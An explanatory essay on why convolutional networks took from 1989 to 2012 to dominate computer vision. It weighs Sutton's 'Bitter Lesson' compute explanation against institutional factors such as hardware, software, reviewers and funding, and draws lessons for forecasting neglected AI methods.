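# What the long delay of convolutional networks teaches about spotting neglected AI methods

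## Convolutional networks from 1989 to 2012

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image. A group under Yann LeCun at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained one to read handwritten zip codes in 1989, and by 1996 American banks were using a successor to read cheques. Most researchers in computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret images, kept using other methods until 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won the field's main contest by about ten percentage points. In 2014 almost every team in that contest used a convolutional network.

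The basic design of convolutional networks changed little in those 23 years, which makes the case useful to anyone trying to forecast AI. The networks were already useful to banks in 1996 but did not come into general use until 2012, so some method that researchers ignore today might be in the same position. To judge that, a forecaster has to know what the networks did, what they needed, and which of those needs nobody could meet at the time.

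### Units, filters and arithmetic

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products along with one more adjustable number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The first layer takes in pixel brightnesses, and each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer has one unit per category, and the network's answer is the category whose unit has the strongest output. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Without the curve, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

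Training starts from random weights. The program feeds in a labelled image, compares the output with the right answer and computes a loss $E$, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The hard part is finding the derivative $\partial E/\partial w$ for thousands or millions of weights without changing each one in turn. Backpropagation finds all of these derivatives in one backward pass. It starts at the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer, reusing at each layer the derivatives it has just computed for the layer above. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces the idea to control theory papers of the early 1960s. It caught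 on among neural network researchers only in the 1980s.

In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input only from a small patch, typically 5 by 5 pixels, and all the units in a group use the same weights. The result is the same as sliding one small filter across the image and recording, at each position, how strongly the filter's pattern (an edge, or the end of a pen stroke) is present. This grid of outputs is called a feature map. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, a 1989 conference paper by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, describes a feature map of 576 units that share 26 parameters: 25 weights and a bias. The map would need 14,976 parameters if each unit had its own filter, and more than 450,000 if each unit had a weight for every point of the 28-by-28 input grid.

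A network with fewer parameters needs less training data. One with many parameters can fit its training examples by accident and then fail on new ones, a problem known as overfitting, and the usual remedy is more examples. Sharing parameters also builds in the fact that a stroke looks much the same wherever it falls in an image. The same filter therefore works across the whole image, and when the image shifts, the feature map shifts with it. Designers usually follow a convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring outputs or keeps only the largest, because the rough layout of features matters more than their exact position.

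Sharing weights does not reduce the arithmetic, though, because the computer still has to apply the filter at every position. In LeNet-5, the best known of the Bell Labs networks, the first layer has only 156 parameters but 122,304 connections, each requiring one multiplication and one addition per image. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts, so each connection takes two FLOP. As a rule of thumb, the backward sweep takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, so a training step takes about three times as much as classifying the image. "Compute" is the total number of FLOP used in training.

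Hardware makers first built graphics processors, or GPUs, to draw video game graphics. A GPU carries out the same simple operation on many values at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few at a time. Convolutional networks run very fast on GPUs because they apply the same filter at thousands of positions. In 1989, the Bell Labs group trained its networks on ordinary workstations.

### Zip codes and cheques

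In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a convolutional network on 7,291 handwritten digits and tested it on another 2,007. The digits came from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and each was scaled to 16 by 16 pixels. The network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 parameters. Training took 23 passes through the data and three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 0.14% of the training digits and 5.0% of the test digits. A gap that wide is a sign of overfitting, so more examples would probably have helped.

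The training run used very little computation by later standards. The forward pass took about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps per digit, and the program processed 167,693 digits, counting repeats. By the rule of thumb above, training took roughly 64 billion FLOP, or about 250,000 operations a second for three days.

The conference paper describes a different and smaller network, which the group had pruned to 2,578 parameters. Its error of 3.4% looks better than 5.0%, but the test set included 700 printed digits, all of which the network got right. Its error on handwriting alone works out at about 4.6%. A post office can hand doubtful digits to a clerk, so the share it must hand over is the more practical figure. Le Cun and colleagues got the error on handwriting down to 1% by rejecting 9% of the digits, though this figure is slightly flattering because they set the rejection thresholds on the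 test digits themselves. Training a network was slow in 1989, but the trained network could already run on a commercial signal-processing chip at 10 to 12 digits a second, including image capture.

The network was new in how little of it the researchers had designed by hand. Every layer learned from the pixels, whereas a year earlier the same laboratory had set the first few layers of its digit reader by hand.

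LeCun and colleagues scaled this up in LeNet-5, a network with 60,000 parameters. They reported in 1998 that it misread 0.95% of 10,000 test digits after training on 60,000. Adding 540,000 artificially distorted copies of the training images cut the error to 0.8%. The strongest of the rivals they tested was the support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between categories with the widest possible margin on either side. Its standard forms had error rates of 1.1% to 1.4%, and a modified version matched LeNet-5 at 0.8%. LeNet-5 needed much less computation, since the standard support vector machine took about 14 million multiply-and-add steps per digit, some forty times as many. But the accuracy results gave readers in 1998 little reason to think that one of these methods would later dominate the field.

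Banks considered an automatic cheque reader worth buying once it could read half of all cheques with under 1% error and leave the rest to human operators. The Bell Labs system, with LeNet-5 at its core, correctly read 82% of 646 machine-printed business cheques, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% at the same error rate. NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built the system into its machines, and several American banks used it from June 1996. The paper's abstract gives the volume as several million cheques a day, but its introduction gives it as millions a month. According to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), AT&T announced its own breakup on the day LeCun was celebrating the launch, and his new employer soon moved him to other work.

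These successes were all on unusually easy images. The digits were small, grey and centred in the frame, and each belonged to one of ten categories. MIT Technology Review reports that researchers elsewhere could not get the approach to work on other problems.

### Hand-designed features and the 2012 contest

Most vision researchers in the following years built their systems in two stages. The first stage used hand-designed features, which were formulas that turned an image into a list of measurements. SIFT, one of the most popular, summarises a small patch by the directions in which its brightness changes. Only the second stage learned from data. It used a general-purpose classifier, often a support vector machine, to sort the measurements into categories.

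This approach made sense given the data available. Until the late 2000s, collections of labelled photographs held tens of thousands of images at most, and a good formula supplies knowledge that so few examples cannot. Fashion also played a part. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, link the decline of neural networks in the 1990s to the rise of support vector machines and related methods, and recall that papers on neural networks were sometimes hard to publish. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes a later remark by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, that convolutional networks had been "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer vision and machine-learning communities" before 2012.

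The contest that ended this period began in 2010. Every team received the same 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, drawn from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. An entry could make five guesses for each test image, and its "top-5" error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists winning errors of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, both achieved with hand-designed features. No team entered a deep neural network, meaning one with many layers, in either year.

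In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered the convolutional network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. The official results list its error rate as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using hand-designed features. The usual comparison of these figures slightly overstates AlexNet's advantage, because the 15.3% entry used extra training images from a larger release of ImageNet. With only the supplied images, the Toronto team scored 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports 18.2% for a single network.

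Even the least favourable of these numbers leaves a gap of eight points, while less than one point separated the next three teams. The best 2012 entry with hand-designed features did no better than the 2011 winner, so the older approach seems to have run out of easy gains just as the new one arrived.

AlexNet clearly descends from LeNet-5, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It had 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, and was trained on twenty times as many images, each containing about 150 times as many numbers. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. The team also used newer techniques. They replaced the traditional S-shaped curve in each unit with a simpler function, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, which made a small network train six times faster in one of their tests. They enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies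 of the images. To reduce overfitting, they used dropout, a recent technique that switches off a random half of the units in some layers at every training step.

The contest drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in its first three years combined, and the great majority used convolutional networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate as 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. A trained person's error rate on the same task is about 5%.

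### Premature and overlooked methods

A method can go unused because it is premature or because it is overlooked. A method is premature if something it needs is unavailable at a feasible price, and overlooked if everything it needs is available but few people try it.

A network of AlexNet's size would have been premature in 1989. Nobody had a million labelled photographs to train it on, and even in 2012 its developers wrote that such networks had until then been "prohibitively expensive to apply in large scale to high-resolution images". Dropout looks more like an overlooked method, because hardly anyone had tried it even though the necessary resources were available. It needs a random-number generator and, by the Toronto team's estimate, about twice as many training steps. The zip-code network took three days to train on a Sun workstation, so dropout would have increased that to roughly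 six.

For a premature method, a forecaster should track the missing ingredient, such as the price of a FLOP or the size of the largest labelled dataset. These often follow fairly steady trends, so a forecaster can estimate when the ingredient will become affordable. A disappointing result before then is little evidence about the method's eventual worth. There is no such trend to extrapolate for an overlooked method. Its timing depends on whether a capable group takes it up and whether there is a public test on which a win would be hard to ignore, but somebody can find out now whether it works by running the experiment. A funder who confuses the two kinds of method may pay for years of work that cannot yet produce good results, or wait for a method that is already workable.

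A premature method can also become an overlooked one when the last thing it needs becomes available and nobody tries it again. Much of the disagreement about convolutional networks is over whether this happened long before 2012 or only shortly before.

The compute explanation is that convolutional networks were delayed mainly because computing was too expensive. Networks big enough for ordinary photographs needed far more computation than researchers could afford in the 1990s, and they beat other methods soon after GPUs made it affordable. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" extends this explanation to AI in general.

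The institutional explanation is that funding, tools, benchmarks, reviewers and fashion mainly determined when convolutional networks caught on. Researchers had built their software and careers around other methods, so few tried large convolutional networks even once they could have. This explanation also includes what Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it happens to suit existing chips and software.

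## The case that the method was waiting for cheaper computing

The best-known argument for the compute explanation is a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and takes his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

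1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Within slightly more than the length of a typical research project, far more computation becomes available.
2. Some general methods keep improving as they get more computation. The two main ones are search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.
3. Building human knowledge of a subject into a program improves the program in the short term.
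4. In the long run such knowledge stops helping and starts to hinder. It complicates the program, and researchers who have invested in it are slow to switch.
5. Therefore general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton gives computer vision only four sentences. He writes that early researchers treated vision as a search for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, and that "today all this is discarded". He says modern networks do much better with "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

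The history of convolutional networks fits this outline well. While computation was scarce, a researcher could get more out of a good formula than out of a learning method that needed an impractical amount of arithmetic. Progress with hand-designed features then stalled just as GPUs made it practical to train a large network. The AlexNet team gave the same diagnosis in a prologue they later added to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, writing that deep networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because they needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". They also expected their own results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

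LeCun and colleagues had made part of this argument in 1998. They wrote that cheap machines with fast arithmetic let designers rely more on brute-force numerical methods than on refined algorithms. But they also credited recent progress to large databases and better learning techniques. If data or techniques were missing for reasons unrelated to computing, cheaper computing alone does not explain the delay.

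### Ideas and data as products of cheap computing

In MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026), Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson argue that ideas and data are themselves "downstream of compute".

Supporters of this view point out that many of the ideas are old. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple trainable unit, in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962. With more computing power, researchers could have tried these ideas properly. Good results would have shown which directions were promising and attracted people and money, and the missing ideas would probably have come sooner. Data depend on computing more directly. Today's huge text collections exist only because billions of people own cheap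 computers and write on the internet. ImageNet fits this account too, since its makers collected the photographs from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

To test whether a rich enough laboratory could simply have bought more hardware, Brown and Fogelson estimate what $10^{26}$ FLOP would have cost at three dates. They take this to be roughly the amount Anthropic's Claude Opus requires. The estimates are in present-day dollars and exclude the cost of data and new algorithms.

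| Year | Hardware | Main assumptions | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC, the US Army's first electronic computer | 500 FLOP per second, non-stop for nine years; $487,000 to build; 150 kW of power | $9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan, then the largest supercomputer | a quarter of its peak of $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per second, for seven years; $97 million to build and upgrade; 8,200 kW | $12 billion |
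| 2026 | rented H100 chips | $1.50 per chip per hour; 40% of a peak of $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second | $105 million |

The 1946 figure is about 70 million times the world's present yearly output, so no budget could have made up for the hardware. By these numbers the cost fell about 719 billion-fold between 1946 and 2012, and 114-fold between 2012 and 2026. (Brown and Fogelson write "719 trillion", a slip that makes some of their later comparisons a thousand times too large.)

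Brown and Fogelson contrast a long era of improving hardware with a recent one of heavy spending. Some of that contrast arises because the first period lasted 66 years and the second only 14. The amount of computation a dollar buys grew at a similar rate in both, about 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and about 1.4-fold a year after, but spending changed. They estimate that the compute invested in notable models grew about 1.5-fold a year up to 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since, so hardware alone can account for the earlier growth but not the later.

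The recent figures are rougher than they look. Titan's rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, while the H100's is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise but good enough for neural networks. The AlexNet team also used gaming GPUs, so a supercomputer's running costs are a poor guide to what they paid for computation.

For convolutional networks, the useful number is the yearly rate at which computation became cheaper. If that rate held steady, computation became about 14,000 times cheaper between 1989 and 2012, and the zip-code network's three-day training run shrank to about 20 seconds on a machine of the same price. That drop is clearly large enough to matter, but it doesn't show when in those 23 years a university group could first have afforded a network the size of AlexNet.

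Brown and Fogelson also quote Widrow and Lehr (1990), who wrote in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* that most researchers simulated their networks on serial computers, which carry out one operation at a time, and that limited speed kept the networks small. Brown and Fogelson leave out the rest of the sentence, which adds that even small networks had handled some surprisingly difficult problems. Widrow and Lehr give examples with fewer than 150 units, including undersea mine detection and speech generation. They also warn that enormous processing power will do little good unless people learn to use it effectively. Their paper is therefore good evidence that computing limited the size of networks in 1990, but much weaker evidence that nothing else held the field back.

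The claim that new ideas follow from advances in compute is hard to test. Anyone could have tried dropout in 1989, for example. Brown and Fogelson could reply that nobody looks hard for a cure for overfitting in huge networks before huge networks exist. That is plausible, although the 1989 network overfitted too. But they could say something similar about any idea, however late it arrived, so the claim does not help much in predicting when an idea will arrive.

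### Convolution as built-in knowledge

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that people designed convolutional networks, which are among the most celebrated successes of deep learning, around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in an image. Making a network learn this fact from examples would multiply the computation by many orders of magnitude. On this view, computer vision counts against Sutton because the successful method had human knowledge built into it.

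The people who built convolutional networks saw a need for built-in knowledge. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that no learning technique can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task. The AlexNet team credited convolutional networks with "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", and said their model needed such assumptions to make up for the data they did not have. Sutton's essay also contains a tension, because it lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, but convolution builds in the symmetry that a cat is still a cat when it is shifted within an image.

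Defenders of Sutton can reply that some assumptions fix more in advance than others. The assumptions behind convolution hold for photographs, handwriting and X-rays alike, and the network still has to learn every filter, whereas SIFT's designers chose its measurements themselves. Sutton takes a similar line in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, and he thinks AI needs sophisticated algorithms, provided they scale with computation and not with human input. His complaint is that in practice, people fond of existing knowledge have tended to neglect learning.

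This seems right to me as a reading of the essay, but it turns a sharp rule into a matter of degree.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that any method that makes meaningful predictions starts from an assumption that does not come from the data. The most general one they consider is a preference for short programs. Given unlimited computation, a learner with that preference can compete with any computable rival to within a constant, which becomes large when the rival is a specialist with background knowledge. A weaker assumption therefore requires more data and computation, and whether it is worth using depends on how much of each a researcher has.

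Convolution itself may have lost ground to a more general method, as Sutton describes. The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, cuts an image into patches and learns from data which patches to relate to one another, with far fewer built-in assumptions about locality or position. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) states the usual view that built-in assumptions often speed up early training but can limit performance once data are plentiful. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) offers some indirect support, since it compares vision models by how well they align with the brain's visual system rather than by accuracy. After little training, a brain-inspired convolutional network called CORnet-S aligned well and vision transformers lagged, but with more training the gap narrowed and transformers could overtake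 it. However, some designers have since put locality back into transformers.

Research on molecules, however, is evidence against Sutton's fourth premise. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, and a designer can build this symmetry into a network or leave the network to learn it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict energies and forces. The networks with more of the symmetry built in gained more from each increase in compute, so their lead widened with scale, whereas Sutton's premise predicts that it would narrow.

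However, their largest networks had to fit on a single GPU, and they left out ordinary transformers, the general method a follower of Sutton would most want to see in the comparison, because training became unstable at larger sizes. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) describes a transformer of this kind that learned physical structure from atomic coordinates alone, and calls it an existence proof. It shows that the general method can work, but not whether it needs less computing. For now, the premise that built-in knowledge eventually becomes a hindrance looks sound for detailed formulas such as SIFT but doubtful for exact symmetries.

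Brooks also objects that deep learning moves human effort elsewhere without removing it. People now design the network and label the training images, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to leave that work out. A defender can answer that labelling a photograph takes no theory of vision, and that a million labels can be bought. But labels are human input, and Sutton now objects to methods that scale with human input, so AlexNet is a mixed example by his standard.

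### General methods that lost

Sutton's examples are contests that general methods won. To know how far to trust the pattern, a forecaster also needs examples of general methods that people scaled up and that still lost. The essay doesn't list any, but its speech example includes one, hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the visible output of a chain of hidden states. In a competition in the 1970s, these general methods, which used a lot of computation, beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Deep learning later overtook them.

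Someone applying Sutton's lesson to computer vision in 1998 could reasonably have backed support vector machines, fully connected networks or convolutional networks. The support vector machine was a general-purpose learner, and its standard version needed far more arithmetic than LeNet-5. Fully connected networks assume less about images than convolutional networks do, and they were available throughout, yet a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

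Even the chess example combined computation with human knowledge. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. It also evaluated each position using roughly 8,000 features, many of which drew on chess expertise, as the physicist Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on Sutton's essay. AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone, but Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He concludes that hybrids of knowledge and computation often win in the medium term, which is the period most forecasts cover.

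Nielsen also complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Sutton comes closest to giving a timescale when he remarks that massively more computation arrives in slightly more time than a research project takes. At the historical rate, computation gets about eight times cheaper in five years. His own examples took much longer. Success in Go came 20 years after success in chess, and the change in language processing took decades. Someone who had read the essay in 1989 would have been right to prefer learning to hand-designed features, but might then have waited 23 years to see it succeed on photographs. The essay also doesn't explain why the breakthrough came in 2012 and not a few years earlier, when some researchers were already training convolutional networks on GPUs.

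The lesson is no better for choosing between general methods. Large language models have used more computation than almost anything before them, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the bitter lesson, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. If Sutton has trouble placing them, others can hardly use his lesson to rank candidate methods. It works better as Nielsen treats it, as a rule of thumb to check against evidence.

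### Twenty years of conference abstracts

In *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024), Mojtaba Yousefi and Jack Collins tried to measure how far computer vision researchers had absorbed the lesson. They randomly sampled about 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, a leading conference in the field. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five criteria: learning over engineering, search over rules of thumb, ability to scale with computation, generality, and reliance on basic principles over imitation of the human mind.

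Average marks for learning and for scaling rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, while marks for search did not rise. Yousefi and Collins also compared each paper's total mark with its citations as of July 2024. They found no relationship for papers from 2010 and 2011. For papers from 2015, each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations, and the marks accounted for 17% of the variation. The link disappeared for papers from 2021 and partly returned for later papers.

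Abstracts record what authors chose to advertise, so the study can show when researchers changed how they described their work. The change was steepest after AlexNet's win. The study cannot show why it happened, because cheaper GPUs and a rush to copy the winner would both produce such a rise. Distinguishing the compute explanation from the institutional one would require knowing who had enough computing power before 2012 and chose not to use it on large networks, and abstracts do not contain that information.

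In their instructions to the models, Yousefi and Collins listed neural networks and deep learning as examples of learning, and hand-crafted features as an example of engineering. A rising mark may therefore partly reflect more frequent mentions of deep learning. The three models agreed fairly well on every criterion except basic principles, but they could easily share a bias, and no human experts marked the papers for comparison.

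### Projecting the cost of compute

A forecaster who accepts the compute explanation should start with prices. Suppose that a training run big enough to show what a method can do would cost $C$ today, that a group willing to try it would spend $B$, and that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor $g$ each year. The method comes within reach after

$$t = \frac{\ln (C/B)}{\ln g}$$

years. With a cost of \$1 billion, a budget of \$10 million and $g = 1.4$, the wait is about 14 years. If the budget also doubles every year, it drops to about four and a half.

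The answer therefore depends heavily on budgets, which are harder to project than prices. Brown and Fogelson calculate that if spending on frontier training runs kept growing at its current pace, it would exceed the world's output by 2040, so its growth has to slow at some point. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a more immediate reason to expect a slowdown, which is that delays accumulate as computing projects get larger. Price projections are somewhat uncertain too. Brooks warned in 2019 that progress in chips was slowing, while Nielsen guessed that computation per dollar might still improve a millionfold over the next few decades. But a neglected method seldom attracts a frontier budget, so the price trend is the safer guide to when it will become practical.

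The forecaster also needs a fairly long list of methods that could make use of additional computation. For each method, the forecaster needs to know whether more computation keeps reducing its errors, and whether each increase in scale requires a matching increase in expert labour. In 1998 such a list might well have included convolutional networks, support vector machines and hidden Markov models, and no one could have told from the price of computing which of the three to back.

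## The case that funding, tools and opinion set the date

The institutional explanation attributes most of the delay to differences in the conditions for working on neural networks and on other methods, such as support vector machines. In any given year, a chip cost the same for either use, but it did not run both methods equally well. Researchers using the two methods also differed in how much ready-made code they could borrow, how reviewers received their work, and how easily they could find students and grants. The evidence is much better for some of these mechanisms than for others.

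### Chips built for other work

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives the fullest account of how hardware can determine when an idea succeeds. It starts from the "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that success requires several things to go right at once, so one missing thing is enough to make an idea fail. For example, Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but had trouble making its parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered his main ideas a century later, when they had the electronics to build one.

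Hooker's main example, in a passage headed "The Lost Decades", is neural networks. By her dating, researchers had backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it twice. A Japanese group published a network with a convolutional design in 1982, and LeCun's group combined the two ideas in 1989. Neural networks won wide acceptance about three decades after most of the pieces existed, and Hooker blames much of the gap on processors. Chipmakers had concentrated on general-purpose processors, which became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Anyone who designed a specialised chip risked losing its advantage to the next general-purpose one. But general-purpose processors suited neural networks poorly, because they work through instructions one after another and fetch data from memory through a single channel, while a neural network consists mostly of simple multiplications that could all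 run at the same time.

In the early 1980s, neural network researchers argued in a collection of essays co-edited by Hinton that their approach needed massively parallel machines. Several groups then built unusual computers, but Hooker reports that most of these suited logic programming better than neural networks. The few chips meant for neural networks were expensive to revise and had no consumer market to fund the next version. The maker of the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from 1985, went bankrupt after its money from DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran out. GPUs had a consumer market because people bought them to play games, and in the 2000s researchers began to train networks on them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. Hooker reports that another team did the same task a year later with two cores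 and four GPUs.

Her argument partly supports both explanations of the delay. The 1990s had plenty of raw computing power, but in a form that suited other methods. Supporters of the compute explanation can say that the kind of computing neural networks needed was too expensive until GPUs arrived. Supporters of the institutional explanation can say that it was expensive because of chipmakers' profits, the end of a military grant and the slow growth of the games market, none of which had to do with the merits of neural networks.

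A rough calculation shows how much of the delay unsuitable chips could explain. Suppose that the computation a dollar buys grew 1.5-fold a year, and that somebody in the 1990s had built a chip that ran neural networks $k$ times as efficiently as an ordinary processor at the same price. Its owners would have been ahead of everyone else by

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln 1.5}$$

years. A tenfold advantage is worth nearly six years and a hundredfold advantage a little over eleven. To cover all 23 years from 1989 to 2012, the chip would have needed an advantage of more than ten-thousandfold. The hardware lottery could therefore account for a large part of the delay, but hardly for the whole of it.

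Hooker overstates the case when she writes that on ordinary processors "it simply wasn't possible" to train deep networks with multiple layers. LeNet-5 had several layers, and American banks were using it in 1996. The bottleneck in fetching data from memory also matters less for convolutional layers than for others. The parameters of LeNet-5's first layer fit in a processor's fast local memory, and the network uses each of them 784 times per image. The number of multiplications limited the speed of such a layer. Memory is a much bigger problem in fully connected layers, which use each weight only once per image. Hooker grants that nobody can easily tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and that there are few cases to learn from.

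### Code that few people had

Hooker makes a similar argument about software. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master LISP or Prolog, languages well suited to logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, and most people who worked on them used low-level languages such as C++. A neural network toolbox for Matlab, a commercial program for numerical work, appeared in the early 1990s. Torch followed in 2002, as did Lush, which LeCun and Bottou developed. The lack of suitable tools helps to explain why neural networks struggled against rule-based AI, but not why they lost ground to support vector machines, which weren't especially suited to LISP either.

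Better evidence comes from *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 conference paper by the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt. They wrote that convolutional networks had not become popular with engineers because they were complicated to program. Backpropagation was the awkward part. In the textbook method, each unit collects derivatives from all the units it feeds in the layer above. The number of those units is constant in a fully connected layer, but in a convolutional layer a unit near the edge of the image feeds fewer units than one in the middle, so the program has to handle many special cases. The researchers' program instead went through the upper layer, where every unit has the same number of inputs, and passed the derivatives down. This could make the step up to 50% slower, but it slowed the whole program by less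 than 20% and made it far easier to write.

They also recommended an automatic check, in which the program changes each input and weight very slightly and compares the effect with the derivative it calculated. The check matters because a network with a coding mistake often still learns fairly well. A newcomer in the 1990s could easily have written a faulty convolutional network, got mediocre results and blamed the method.

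With this simple program and a training set enlarged with wobbly distortions of each digit, they got an error of 0.4% on the standard set of handwritten digits, the best result they knew of. The best support vector machine in their comparison got 0.6%. They used none of the special tricks that had given neural networks a reputation for "arcane black magic", and they suspected that researchers had invented some of those tricks only because computers were slow. Their hardware was about 30 times faster than the machines used in comparable experiments eight years earlier. So slow computers caused part of what looks like a problem of software and reputation.

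The software barrier eventually disappeared. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credit free software such as Theano, Torch and Caffe with greatly increasing the effect of GPUs and large datasets. With these tools, a researcher describes only the forward calculation, and the program works out the derivatives. But a three-person team could write a good convolutional network in 2003, so missing software probably kept some people from trying the method but did not stop a determined group.

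### Reviewers, students and money

Simard and colleagues also provide the best contemporary evidence about reviewers. They report that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely. This does not prove prejudice, because the neural network papers might have been weaker on average if the best researchers had already moved to support vector machines. But either way, a student who heard about the pattern had a good reason to choose another topic.

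David Corfield, an outside observer, formed the same impression of the field a few years later. He attended the 2006 NIPS conference while working with a group in Tübingen that mostly used support vector machines and related techniques. In *Back from NIPS 2006* (Corfield, 2006), he wrote that neural networks had seemed to have "had their day" until Bengio described a new way to train deep ones.

Computer vision researchers were slower to change their minds. In the prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet team recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators at about the time AlexNet succeeded. The reviewers objected that the paper used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. According to the team, most vision researchers thought that a system needed careful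 design by someone who understood the task, and that a machine would never learn to classify objects in ordinary photographs just from labelled examples.

Older stories of hostility to neural networks explain less. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks. Hinton, who began graduate work in 1972, said in *Neural Net Worth*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that the book left people with the impression that neural networks were nonsense, although it "didn't actually say that". People thought he was "completely crazy" to work on them. LeCun recalls reading a paper by Hinton that avoided the taboo on the subject by using coded language. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) repeat an anecdote in which Minsky asks a speaker how "an intelligent young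 man like you" could waste his time on such an idea. They think Minsky and Papert's results led two generations of researchers to largely avoid neural networks. But Simard and his co-authors describe the networks as extremely popular in the early 1990s, so a book from 1969 cannot be the main reason people abandoned them later that decade.

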